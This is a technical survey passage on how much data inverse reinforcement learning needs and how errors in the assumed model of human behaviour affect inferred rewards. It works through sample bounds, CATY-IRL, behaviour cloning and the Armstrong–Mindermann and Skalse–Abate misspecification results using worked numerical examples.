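This is good evidence that the same tasks are easy for each of the algorithms. It is weaker evidence for the accompanying bound, because the figures compare the algorithms with one another, not with the bound's predictions. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each task. Still, the bound shows what a theory of typical difficulty can look like. It is exponential only in the effective horizon, and it depends on the complexity of the network's function class instead of the number of states.

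### The part of difficulty that tables leave out

The original effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation between similar states, and calculating it requires a full list of states. To study what such measures miss, Conserva and colleagues built Pharos, a software library that can present the same task to an agent as either a short list of numbers or an image. They trained DQN and a tabular algorithm on a range of tasks. Tabular measures of difficulty, such as how long it takes to get from one state to another, offered some insight but predicted DQN's performance poorly on their own, and the form of the input often mattered more.

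A network may need far fewer samples than a table because it generalises. But a task that is easy in tabular form may be hard for a network that must first learn to interpret images, so tabular upper bounds are not guaranteed to hold for networks. This complicates the sceptical view, which tends to assume that learning is easier for networks than the bounds suggest.

Conserva and colleagues also find no usable substitute among existing theories. One candidate is the eluder dimension, roughly the longest run of examples a class of functions allows before a learner can predict the next one with confidence. It can be exponentially large even for a shallow network, so common benchmarks would all count as infinitely hard. The decision-estimation coefficient, another candidate, may be finite, but nobody can compute it in practice for these tasks.

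### Does the evidence carry over to IRL?

Nobody seems to have run a test like BRIDGE for IRL. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) comes closest, reporting a "significant gap between the empirical and theoretical bounds" in small experiments. The method needed far fewer samples than its guarantee required. Such a gap is unsurprising for an upper bound and doesn't show that the lower bounds are irrelevant.

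There is also a reason to doubt the analogy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The hardest tasks there give a reward only after one long sequence of actions, and a game built that way would frustrate human players too. In the depot problem, the hard case is an expert who makes one exception, which people often do. Expert optimality requires treating that exception as proof of indifference, which is unusual. If real people rarely produce the hard case, it will be because, under a better model of their behaviour, an exception does not prove indifference.

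Unusual states matter when a planner will optimise the learned reward. The planner looks for states where the reward is high, including states where it is high by mistake, so an error that is rare in the demonstrations may be common in the planner's behaviour. A defender of worst-case analysis could therefore argue that typical difficulty is the wrong standard. But this doesn't make a requirement of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ answers any more useful, since no learner can meet it and it doesn't help us choose between existing learners.

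### What a network can't avoid

The better reply to the sceptic is that the proportional-to-states theorem applies beyond tabular problems. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues point out that it holds for every class of problems that contains the linear ones. They name several such classes that theorists use to study ordinary reinforcement learning in large problems, including those with low eluder dimension, and sketch a similar proof for problems whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known models.

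The theorem also applies to deep networks, because it limits what any learner can conclude from the answers, however it processes them. Any network that can give one value to "street" and another to "courtyard" can represent the hard depot problem. If a more flexible reward lets the street's value differ from depot to depot, one exception no longer forces that value to zero everywhere, but the learner can't tell which route has the higher reward at a depot it skipped.

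A network can therefore avoid these bounds only if its designers change the target or assume more about the expert. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* examines two such assumptions. The first, that nearby states have similar features, doesn't help because it gives no information about whether the expert acts alike in them. The second is that the features of the expert's chosen action change by at most L times the distance between two states. Under this assumption, it is enough to question the expert at points chosen so that every state lies within Δ/(2L) of one of them, where Δ is just below the smallest difference between the features of two distinguishable actions.

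The number of points needed depends on the number of dimensions. If Δ/(2L) is 0.05 and states lie on a line of length 1, ten points are enough. If a state has 20 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, it takes 10²⁰. The paper describes the result as unsatisfactory because it depends mostly on the extra assumption. But anyone who trains a network on a sample of a person's choices and trusts it outside that sample is relying on an assumption of this kind, usually a stronger, unstated one.

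Another option is to allow the expert some error. Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts whose loss lies within a known range, but the ranges in their proof show that the extension is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the operator may lose up to 0.1 per trip on average. If she always takes the street, θ can be anything from −0.1 to 1. If she makes an exception at one of 1,000 depots, θ can be anything from about −0.1001 to 1. The two sets are now about 0.0001 apart, compared with 1 when no error is allowed. The theorem still holds because it concerns learners that can reach any desired accuracy, but a learner that only needs an accuracy of 0.1 can ignore the exception.

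### What a bound for typical problems would need

A bound for typical problems can't simply use the gap in value between the best action and the others, because that gap depends on the unknown reward. Taking the smallest gap over all feasible rewards doesn't work either, because the zero reward is always feasible if the expert is optimal. Its gap is zero, so every problem would count as infinitely hard.

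One way around this is to require a minimum gap β from the start. Metelli and colleagues describe an earlier upper bound by Komanduru and Honorio that does so, of order

(1 + γ²Ξ²) / (αβ²(1 − γ)⁴) · ln(1/δ)

trajectories. Here Ξ is the number of states that can follow a given one, and α is the minimum probability of reaching each state in one step. In the depot problem, a minimum gap removes the hard case completely. An operator who must prefer one route by at least β can't make an exception, so her answer at one depot settles all the others. But the number of states comes back through α, which has to shrink as the states multiply, because a single step can't be likely to reach each of a great many states. Metelli and colleagues also mention earlier analyses that adapt to the individual problem, though the results depend on the rule used to select a reward from the feasible set.

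A bound that predicted how networks perform at IRL would have to measure difficulty by something observable, such as how abruptly the expert's choices change between similar states. It would have to limit the error of the single reward the network returns, or the value lost by acting on that reward, rather than the error of the whole set of rewards. It would also need an account of how the network represents its input, which Conserva and colleagues find missing even for ordinary reinforcement learning. BRIDGE could serve as a first test because its tables contain the true rewards and the optimal policies, which could be used to generate demonstrations. However, those demonstrations would come from a computed expert that never errs, not from a person.

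## The case that bounds based on structure carry over

The bounds don't depend on the number of states if the learner aims for something easier than recovering the feasible set and searches for the reward or policy within a limited class. They depend instead on the size of that class, measured for instance by the number of features in the reward. On this view, the theory applies to large problems wherever such a class describes the person well, and some of its bounds require few enough samples to collect in practice.

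### Measuring how well a reward fits

Lazzati and colleagues call their easier target reward compatibility. They measure it by a gap, the difference between the best achievable value and the expert's value, both under the same candidate reward r:

C(r) = max over π of V^π(r) − V^{π_E}(r).

Rewards in the feasible set have a gap of zero. The set excludes all other rewards, whether they are slightly or badly wrong. In an example from *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, an expert eats a muffin, which she values at 1, instead of a cake at 0.99 or a soup at −1. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup isn't feasible, because it makes the muffin second best, but its gap is only 0.01. A reward of −1 for both the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup has a gap of 2.

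A reward can have a small gap and still be wrong. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a gap of 0.01, although the expert hates the soup and likes the cake. The all-zero reward has no gap. The gap depends only on how the expert's behaviour scores, so compatibility doesn't reduce the ambiguity of IRL.

It does remove the need to know the expert's action in every state. For the operator with 1,000 depots, the street is worth θ and the courtyard zero, so if she takes the street on a fraction f of her trips, her value is θf. The gap between her value and the best possible value is θ(1 − f) when θ is positive and −θf when it is negative, so the learner only has to estimate f. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 185 randomly chosen trips are enough to estimate f to within 0.1 with 95% probability. This gives the gap to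 within 0.1 for every θ between −1 and 1, and the number of trips would be the same for a billion depots.

### The CATY-IRL algorithm

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* builds an algorithm on this idea, CATY-IRL (for "compatibility"). The learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and can run episodes in the environment, starting from the usual initial state. For linear problems the steps are:

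1. Explore the environment without any reward and store the transitions. This step doesn't use the demonstrations.
2. Average the features that the expert collects at each step of the episode.
3. For a candidate reward, multiply these averages by its weights. The total estimates the expert's value.
4. Plan with the stored transitions to estimate the highest value any policy could reach under the same reward.
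5. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and accept the reward if the gap is at most a chosen threshold Δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gaps of all candidate rewards are within ε of the true ones. If Δ = ε, the algorithm then accepts every feasible reward, and any other reward it accepts has a true gap of at most 2ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most

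H³d/ε² · ln(1/δ) demonstrations and H⁵d/ε² · (d + ln(1/δ)) episodes of exploration.

With 10 features, 20 steps, δ = 1/32 and ε = 2, which is a twentieth of the range of total reward, the expressions come to about 69,000 demonstrations and 108 million episodes. The expression for episodes is the same one that applied to the feasible set when the learner already knew the expert's policy, but CATY-IRL doesn't need to know that policy.

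The softer target alone doesn't make tabular problems easier. Without features, exploration needs on the order of H³SA/ε² · (S + ln(1/δ)) episodes in the worst case if the learner must be able to judge any reward, and CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors. If the learner only has to judge a few rewards fixed in advance, the S inside the parentheses drops out. Linear structure alone didn't help when the target was the feasible set, so both the softer target and linear structure are needed to remove the dependence on the number of states.

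*How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* acknowledges that linear problems are too restrictive for most applications, and it contains no experiments. The restriction is severe for text, where each combination of a text and a next token always leads to its own longer text. Writing these transition probabilities as a product of d features and d weights requires d to be at least the number of possible longer texts, so the linear form doesn't make the problem smaller. However, Lazzati and colleagues give sufficient conditions for extending CATY-IRL to other classes of problems. The restriction also matters less for the demonstrations than for exploration. In a problem with a finite number of states, the bound on demonstrations requires only the reward to be linear, and for text the transitions are already known.

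### A faster rate for linear rewards

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a linear reward, r = θ·φ, and leaves the transitions general. Its model of the expert is the soft-optimal one. Write τ = 1/β for the temperature, so that a higher τ means more random choices. The method finds the θ that minimises

max over π of [V^π(r) + τ · entropy(π)] − average total reward of the demonstrations,

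where the entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's choices are, added up over the episode. This min-max objective is close to the compatibility gap, with a bonus for randomness. The bonus prevents the all-zero reward from winning automatically, because the best policy under that reward chooses at random, and demonstrations that favour one route fall short of it.

For the delivery robot, let τ = 1 and let w be the reward of the street minus that of the courtyard. If the operator takes the street on 80% of trips, the objective is ln(1 + eʷ) − 0.8w. It equals 0.69 at w = 0 and 0.65 at w = 3, and its minimum is 0.50 at w = ln 4, or about 1.39. This is the same difference inferred earlier from how often she lapses.

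The same 0.50 is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted policy gives to each of her choices, so the min-max method has found the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the two methods are equivalent for any class of rewards when the data are unlimited, and also for finite data when transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the objectives differ by a term that reflects luck, such as a gate being open unusually often during the demonstrations. The term is zero on average but not in a finite sample. It can give maximum likelihood over rewards several local optima, while the min-max objective stays convex.

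The main theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trips and those of the learned policy. This is the average, over the expert's trips, of ln(probability under the expert ÷ probability under the learned policy), measured in nats. Previous guarantees for IRL shrank as 1/√n. Here the excess divergence over the best reward in the class shrinks as 1/n. When transitions are deterministic and the problem is well specified, meaning that some θ reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, the large-sample formula is

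expected excess divergence ≈ d/(2n).

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, a plausible width for the last layer of a language model. For a divergence of 0.05 nats, the formula gives n = 4,096/(2 × 0.05), or about 41,000 demonstrations. Halving the divergence doubles the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the number of states or the length of the episode.

A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this growth with d and n in the same setting. Even if the learner knows that the true θ lies in a tiny region around any θ₀ at which the behaviour identifies the reward, for large n every method has a squared error (weighted as explained below) of at least order τd/n for some θ in the region, with probability at least one half. The sceptic's objection that hard cases are rare is weaker here, because the bound holds around every such θ₀ and not only in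 a specially built problem. The bound would not apply if the learner knew more, for instance that only 50 of the 4,096 weights differ from zero.

### What the 41,000 demonstrations would give

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.05 nats guarantees only that the probability of any event differs by at most 16 percentage points between the expert and the learned policy, so the learned policy could lose up to 16% of the range of total reward. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% this way takes a divergence of 0.005 nats, or about 410,000 demonstrations. With n demonstrations, the divergence shrinks as 1/n, but this bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√n.

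The formula also counts only demonstrations and leaves out computation. Evaluating the min-max objective for one θ requires finding the best policy under that reward, and the learner has to do this again whenever θ changes. This takes one line of arithmetic for the robot, but for text it requires running reinforcement learning over complete texts, a problem the theorem assumes the learner can solve.

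The accuracy of the learned reward itself depends on which choices the expert varies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* weights errors in θ by the Hessian of the objective, a matrix that measures how sharply the fit worsens when θ moves in each direction. A small eigenvalue means large changes to the reward in the corresponding direction barely alter the predicted behaviour.

If we drop the limits on the size of rewards, we can compare two operators after each has made 10,000 trips. With τ = 1, the Hessian for w is p(1 − p), where p is the share of trips on which the operator takes the street.

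| Share of trips by the street | Hessian | Expected excess divergence, nats | Typical error in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.00005 | 0.025 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.32 |

The method predicts both operators' trips equally well, but its estimate of the second operator's reward is 13 times less accurate because it rests on the roughly ten trips she took through the courtyard. If an eigenvalue is zero, as it is for adding the same amount to both routes' rewards, no number of demonstrations can determine that part of the reward. The theorem therefore assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is positive. A small positive eigenvalue does little harm if the robot only has to imitate the operator in the same streets, but it matters when a planner uses the reward elsewhere.

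The smallest eigenvalue also determines when the finite-sample theorem starts to apply. With deterministic transitions, a well-specified reward and τ = 1, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the features a trip collects. Its d eigenvalues sum to the total variance, which is limited, so the smallest is at most 1/d of the total. Substituting this into the theorem's condition on n gives a threshold of at least order d² · ln(1/δ). For 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million. A second version of the theorem has no threshold, but its bound includes an extra factor that grows with the size of the rewards relative to the temperature. The 41,000 is therefore an estimate from large-sample theory, and the finite-sample guarantee may require far more data.

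### When direct imitation does as well

A learner who only wants to act like the expert can skip the reward. In behaviour cloning, it trains a policy to predict the expert's next action, without any planning or access to the environment. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also how language models learn to predict text. If the expert's policy belongs to a finite class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

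squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where the Hellinger distance is another measure of how different two distributions of trips are, and its square runs from 0 to 2. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalisation, the bound is of order d/n up to logarithms. This is the same rate as for IRL with d reward features.

For a deterministic expert, the value lost is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the range of total reward. In the earlier tabular example with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies if the same policy applies at every step, and about 23,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 5% of R at δ = 0.05. The learner needs no queries to the environment, while estimating the feasible set takes millions. The episode length H doesn't appear in the bound because the same policy applies at every step. With a separate policy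 for each step, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H.

People do vary their choices, and for such experts the bound on lost value shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that this rate can't be improved in general. The 1/√n term depends on how much the expert's choices differ in value, so it is small for an expert who alternates between nearly equal options.

They also tested the theory by training networks to imitate reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. When the total reward was rescaled to a fixed range, longer episodes did not increase the loss in the walking task and slightly reduced it in the game. In a simplified test of text generation with transformers, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut. These results are direct evidence that one prediction of a structure-based theory holds for deep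 networks in imitation learning. However, the experts were computer programs rather than humans, and none of the tests inferred a reward.

If imitation achieves the same rate, the case for inferring a reward depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. Suppose the robot delivers across a whole city and the operator cares about ten properties of a road. Her choice at each corner depends on the destination and the full map, so her policy may have no simple formula, but her reward has only ten weights. With d = 10, the formula d/(2n) gives 0.05 nats for 100 demonstrations, and the planner works out the routes. In other tasks, a simple rule describes the behaviour and no reward in the class produces it, so imitation is the better choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws the same distinction.

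### When no model in the class is exactly right

If the reward class is misspecified, the 1/n rate still holds, but only for convergence to the best reward in the class. Suppose the operator takes the street on 95% of trips on wet days and 65% on dry days, and half of all days are wet. The best prediction from a reward with no feature for the weather is 80% every day, which is 15 percentage points off on both wet and dry days. As demonstrations accumulate, the divergence settles at 0.077 nats, above the target of 0.05. A wrong model of how people choose has a similar effect.

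For sequences, the best-fitting model may also not be the closest one. Suppose a person writes texts of 1,000 tokens, and model A matches her exactly except on one text in 10,000, where it gives each token a probability e⁵ (about 150) times lower than hers. Each such text adds 5 nats per token, or 5,000 in total, so A's divergence is 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 nats. If model B is somewhat wrong on every text but has a divergence of only 0.3 nats, maximum likelihood selects B. Yet A is much closer to her in Hellinger distance, which correctly reflects that A matches her on 9,999 texts out of 10,000.

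*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. When the class contains a model at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the expert, maximum likelihood may return one at a squared distance of order ε²H, however much data it has. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000 steps, that is of order 0.1. The result is compatible with the theorem for linear rewards because the theorem compares the learner with the best reward as measured by divergence, and B is better by that measure.

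Rohatgi and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids the factor of H, limiting the loss to a constant multiple of ε², but it is impractical because it requires a min-max search over products of H probability ratios. They also prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each token must incur a factor of order H on some problem, although the misspecification in their example is exponentially small. For models that are linear in fixed features, they show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor below every power of H. The bounds therefore depend on the horizon again as soon as the class is slightly wrong, which is normal for a model of people.

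### From fixed features to trained networks

The linear results apply to a network whose earlier layers stay frozen while the learner fits the last one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions pretrained representations as a possible source of features, and Rohatgi and colleagues describe linear models as simplified transformers with frozen features. The features must be chosen before the learner sees the demonstrations. If training adjusts all the layers to the same demonstrations, d no longer counts everything the learner chose, and the figure of 41,000 is no longer justified.

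The behaviour-cloning bound doesn't have this limitation, since it covers any finite class of policies, including all settings of a network's weights. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, so ln|Π| is about 78 billion. The bound on the squared Hellinger distance falls below 2, the maximum value of that distance, only after about 78 billion demonstrations. The theorem holds for such a network but is uninformative at realistic sample sizes. Someone fine-tuning the whole network presumably needs between 41,000 and 78 billion demonstrations, and neither theorem narrows that range.

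A different approach replaces the count of weights with an assumption about smoothness. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for rewards inferred with neural networks, in two stages. They first fit a network to the policy of a soft-optimal expert by maximum likelihood. They then convert the policy into a reward of the form

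r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + f(s) − γ · (average of f over next states),

where changing f is the potential shaping described earlier, which leaves the policy unchanged. They pick the f that makes the average squared reward smallest. In a one-step version of the robot problem with τ = 1, an operator who takes the street on 80% of trips gets a reward of 0.28 for the street and −1.11 for the courtyard. The difference is again 1.39. The level comes from the rule for choosing f, not from anything she did.

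Suppose a state has k coordinates between 0 and 1, and the expert's action values are smooth functions of them, with smoothness b. For a class of sparse networks, the squared error of the reward shrinks as N^(−2b/(2b+k)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of steps in one long recording of the expert. The table shows how much longer the recording must be to cut this error tenfold when b = 2.

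| Reward model | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|
| Linear in fixed features | 10 times |
| Smooth, 1 coordinate | 18 times |
| Smooth, 4 coordinates | 100 times |
| Smooth, 20 coordinates | 1 million times |
| Smooth, 84 × 84 greyscale image | 10¹⁷⁶⁵ times |

Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a version of the problem in which f is given. Assuming only smoothness therefore leads to data requirements as impractical as those from counting states. The exponent depends on all k coordinates, including any the expert ignores. If an operator reacts only to the positions of two objects in a picture, which take four coordinates to describe, a bound that used this fact might require 100 times more data rather than 10¹⁷⁶⁵ times more, but this theorem doesn't use such information.

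The guarantee has other limits. It measures error on average over the states the expert visits, so it provides little assurance about other states. It applies to the best-fitting network in the class, but doesn't cover whether training would find that network. Computing the reward exactly also requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate them with a set of basis functions, which adds an error that shrinks more slowly when there are more coordinates.

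Because the first stage fits the policy, the method doesn't benefit when the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces, which is where IRL had an advantage over imitation. The min-max objective could benefit from a simpler reward, since it is equivalent to maximum likelihood for neural rewards as well as linear ones. However, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the 1/n rate only for linear rewards and leaves more general classes to future work.

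## The case that the model of the human matters more than the number of demonstrations

The sample bounds so far assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Some assume an optimal expert and others a soft-optimal one, but real people procrastinate, forget things and act on false beliefs. On the third view, the model of the human matters more than the number of demonstrations, because more demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the error from a wrong model.

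Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time. Under the soft-optimal model, the log-odds of her choice equal β times the difference in reward, so

r_A − r_B = ln(0.73/0.27) / β ≈ 0.99/β.

The difference is about 1 if β is 1 and about 2 if β is 0.5. But perhaps A always comes first on the list, and she is drawn to whatever comes first. If this pull adds b to the log-odds, the difference is (0.99 − b)/β, so she prefers B if b is 1.5.

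| Model of the person | Inferred r_A − r_B | Standard error, 100 choices | Standard error, 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| β = 1, with a pull of 1.5 towards A | −0.51 | 0.23 | 0.023 |

All three models predict the 73% exactly, so more choices of the same kind won't help distinguish them. If her β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the inferred reward difference is off by 1. After about five choices, this bias is larger than the standard error. Going from 100 to 10,000 choices makes the standard error ten times smaller but leaves the bias unchanged.

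### Inferring goals from complete data

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem". A learner with unlimited computing power is given a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. There is no sampling error, yet Christiano considers the problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

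Christiano argues that a more accurate model of a person only leads to better mimicry. A system meant to outperform her has to separate her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour, which requires a model of her errors. Predictive accuracy doesn't help to choose that model, since a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes the mistakes. He doubts that writing down how people depart from rationality is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

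He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The argument also doesn't apply to imitation, because a learner that only has to match the expert doesn't need to separate her goals from her mistakes.

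### How standard models misread people

In a post from the same series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of how a wrong model of the human leads to wrong inferences about what people want. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else keeps forgetting a password, and the learner may infer that he wants to keep resetting it.

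They also simulate a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and the learner has to infer R, the reward she attaches to finishing. Because finishing early is slightly better, an optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that models her as optimal with some random noise assigns very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing for her. When she finishes, its estimate returns roughly to where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise.

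A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, under which a person divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + kt. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring, because someone who cares can still delay. Suppose that k = 1 and that Alice receives a reward of 6 on day 10 if she finishes in time. On day 1, the reward is worth 0.6 to her. Working today costs 1, for a total of −0.4, while planning to work tomorrow has a discounted cost of 0.5, for a total of +0.1. She therefore waits, and makes the same choice every day until day 9, when she can't delay any longer. The reward is then worth 3 to her, which is more than the cost of working, so she works.

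Long plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A learner that infers her goal but gets some details wrong may do worse, so choosing the model with the best predictions can select the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that inferring her goal should also help predict how she does the task, but they point out that language models built on grammatical trees predicted words worse than models that didn't use grammar.

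They also doubt that the largest datasets contain the right information. Facebook's logs hold trillions of data points, but they cover only what people do online. The logs may show that a student read her course notes, but not that she took the exam and got an internship because of it.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate rewards from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of her skill and biases. The learner already knows the environment and her policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

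Their first result is that every reward function R fits the observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The delivery robot's operator may take the street because she likes it, or she may hate it and take it anyway because her planner always produces that route. Observing her in more environments would reduce the ambiguity if she were an optimal expert, but it need not help here, because it adds entries to π and a planner that always returns the longer π still fits.

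A robot that doesn't know the reward can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the robot adopts, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. If each route is worth between −1 and 1, the robot can lose at most 2 per trip. Choosing between the routes by coin toss limits the average loss to 1, and no other way of mixing them guarantees a smaller loss.

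A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then construct three absurd pairs that all fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner returns π whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
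- She gets −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is little more than a copy of π with a few lines of code added. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. For a small constant c, therefore,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one. The absurd pairs are tied for simplest, or nearly so.

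The next step reverses the reward by changing the sign of R in the true pair and adding a line to the planner that changes it back. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. A simplicity rule therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues her goals competently from someone who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, arguing informally, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a simplicity rule would reject it outright. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when asked again, so a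 division into goals and mistakes contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

The tie between a reward and its opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to defeat the simplicity rule. The results do depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit them to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The theorem doesn't contradict the sample bounds, which all assume a planner fixed in advance. It applies to a learner that must infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour using only simplicity.

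They conclude that such a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

The choice between A and B shows what such an assumption does. Suppose an experimenter varies the order of the list, and the person picks A 73% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 1 and −2. If the order is only a distraction, their average, −0.5, is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and half the distance between them, 1.5, is the effect of being listed first. But if the list is in order of urgency, she may want the first item because it is first, and the same percentages then reflect her preferences. The experiment measures the effect of order precisely, but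 someone still has to decide whether that effect is a mistake.

### Which modelling errors do no harm

In practice, people who use IRL do assume a planner, so the next question is how wrong that planner can be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for unlimited data. The learner assumes one model of the expert, but a different model generates the behaviour, and the learner returns a reward that fits the behaviour under its assumed model. The paper uses two standards for a good result. The weaker standard requires the learned and true rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

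| Assumed model | Same optimal policies if the real expert | Same ranking of all policies if the real expert |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is soft-optimal with any β |
| Optimal | takes exactly the optimal actions, and all of them | no guarantee |

For the person who picks A 73% of the time, a wrong β is therefore harmless by both standards, because it doubles or halves the inferred difference but leaves A ahead. A weak bias is harmless by the weaker standard. If A is worth 1 more than B and a pull of 0.5 favours B, she still picks A 62% of the time, so the learner identifies the better option but gets the size of the difference wrong. If B is worth 0.5 more and a pull of 1.5 favours A, she picks the worse option more often, and neither guarantee holds.

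The weaker standard may not be enough if β varies between situations. Suppose the operator prefers the street to the courtyard by 0.5 and makes that choice in the morning, when her β is 2. She prefers the lift to the stairs by 2 and makes that choice in the evening, when her β is 0.5. Both choices have log-odds of 1, so a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1 in each case. The robot still chooses correctly when it faces the two choices separately. But on a new trip where it has to give up either the street or the lift, it treats the losses as equal, although losing the lift is four times as bad.

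The optimality model tolerates no error. This supports the earlier suspicion that expert optimality, not just the number of states, makes the feasible set so fragile.

### How a small error can become a large one

In the same paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can't be sure of getting even the optimal policies right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that being nearly right about either doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in the earlier paper.

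The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. Calculating it starts with removing the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and rescaling what is left to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. At 0.5, the rescaled rewards are 60 degrees apart.

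One theorem covers small disturbances of the expert's policy, whether from bias or sampling. If the model of the expert is continuous, as the soft-optimal model is, no disturbance is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. For example, in a one-step choice where the street is worth 0.72 and the courtyard 0.70, a soft-optimal operator with β = 1 takes the street 50.5% of the time. If the values are swapped, she takes it 49.5% of the time. A disturbance of one percentage point can therefore make one reward look like its opposite.

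Two other theorems show that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities rules out a limit below 0.5 on the distance. For the discount factor, suppose the courtyard gives 89.5 on entry and −100 one step later, while the street gives nothing. To an operator with a discount factor of 0.89, the courtyard is worth 89.5 − 89 = 0.5, so she takes it 62% of the time. Under the same reward, a learner that assumes 0.90 values the courtyard at −0.5, so it rejects the true reward and picks another, such as 0.5 on entry and nothing afterwards. A planner that uses 0.90 then chooses the courtyard under the learned reward and the street under the true one. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The fork with two doors is a similar case for transitions, since a probability of 0.501 instead of 0.499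 reversed the inferred preference.

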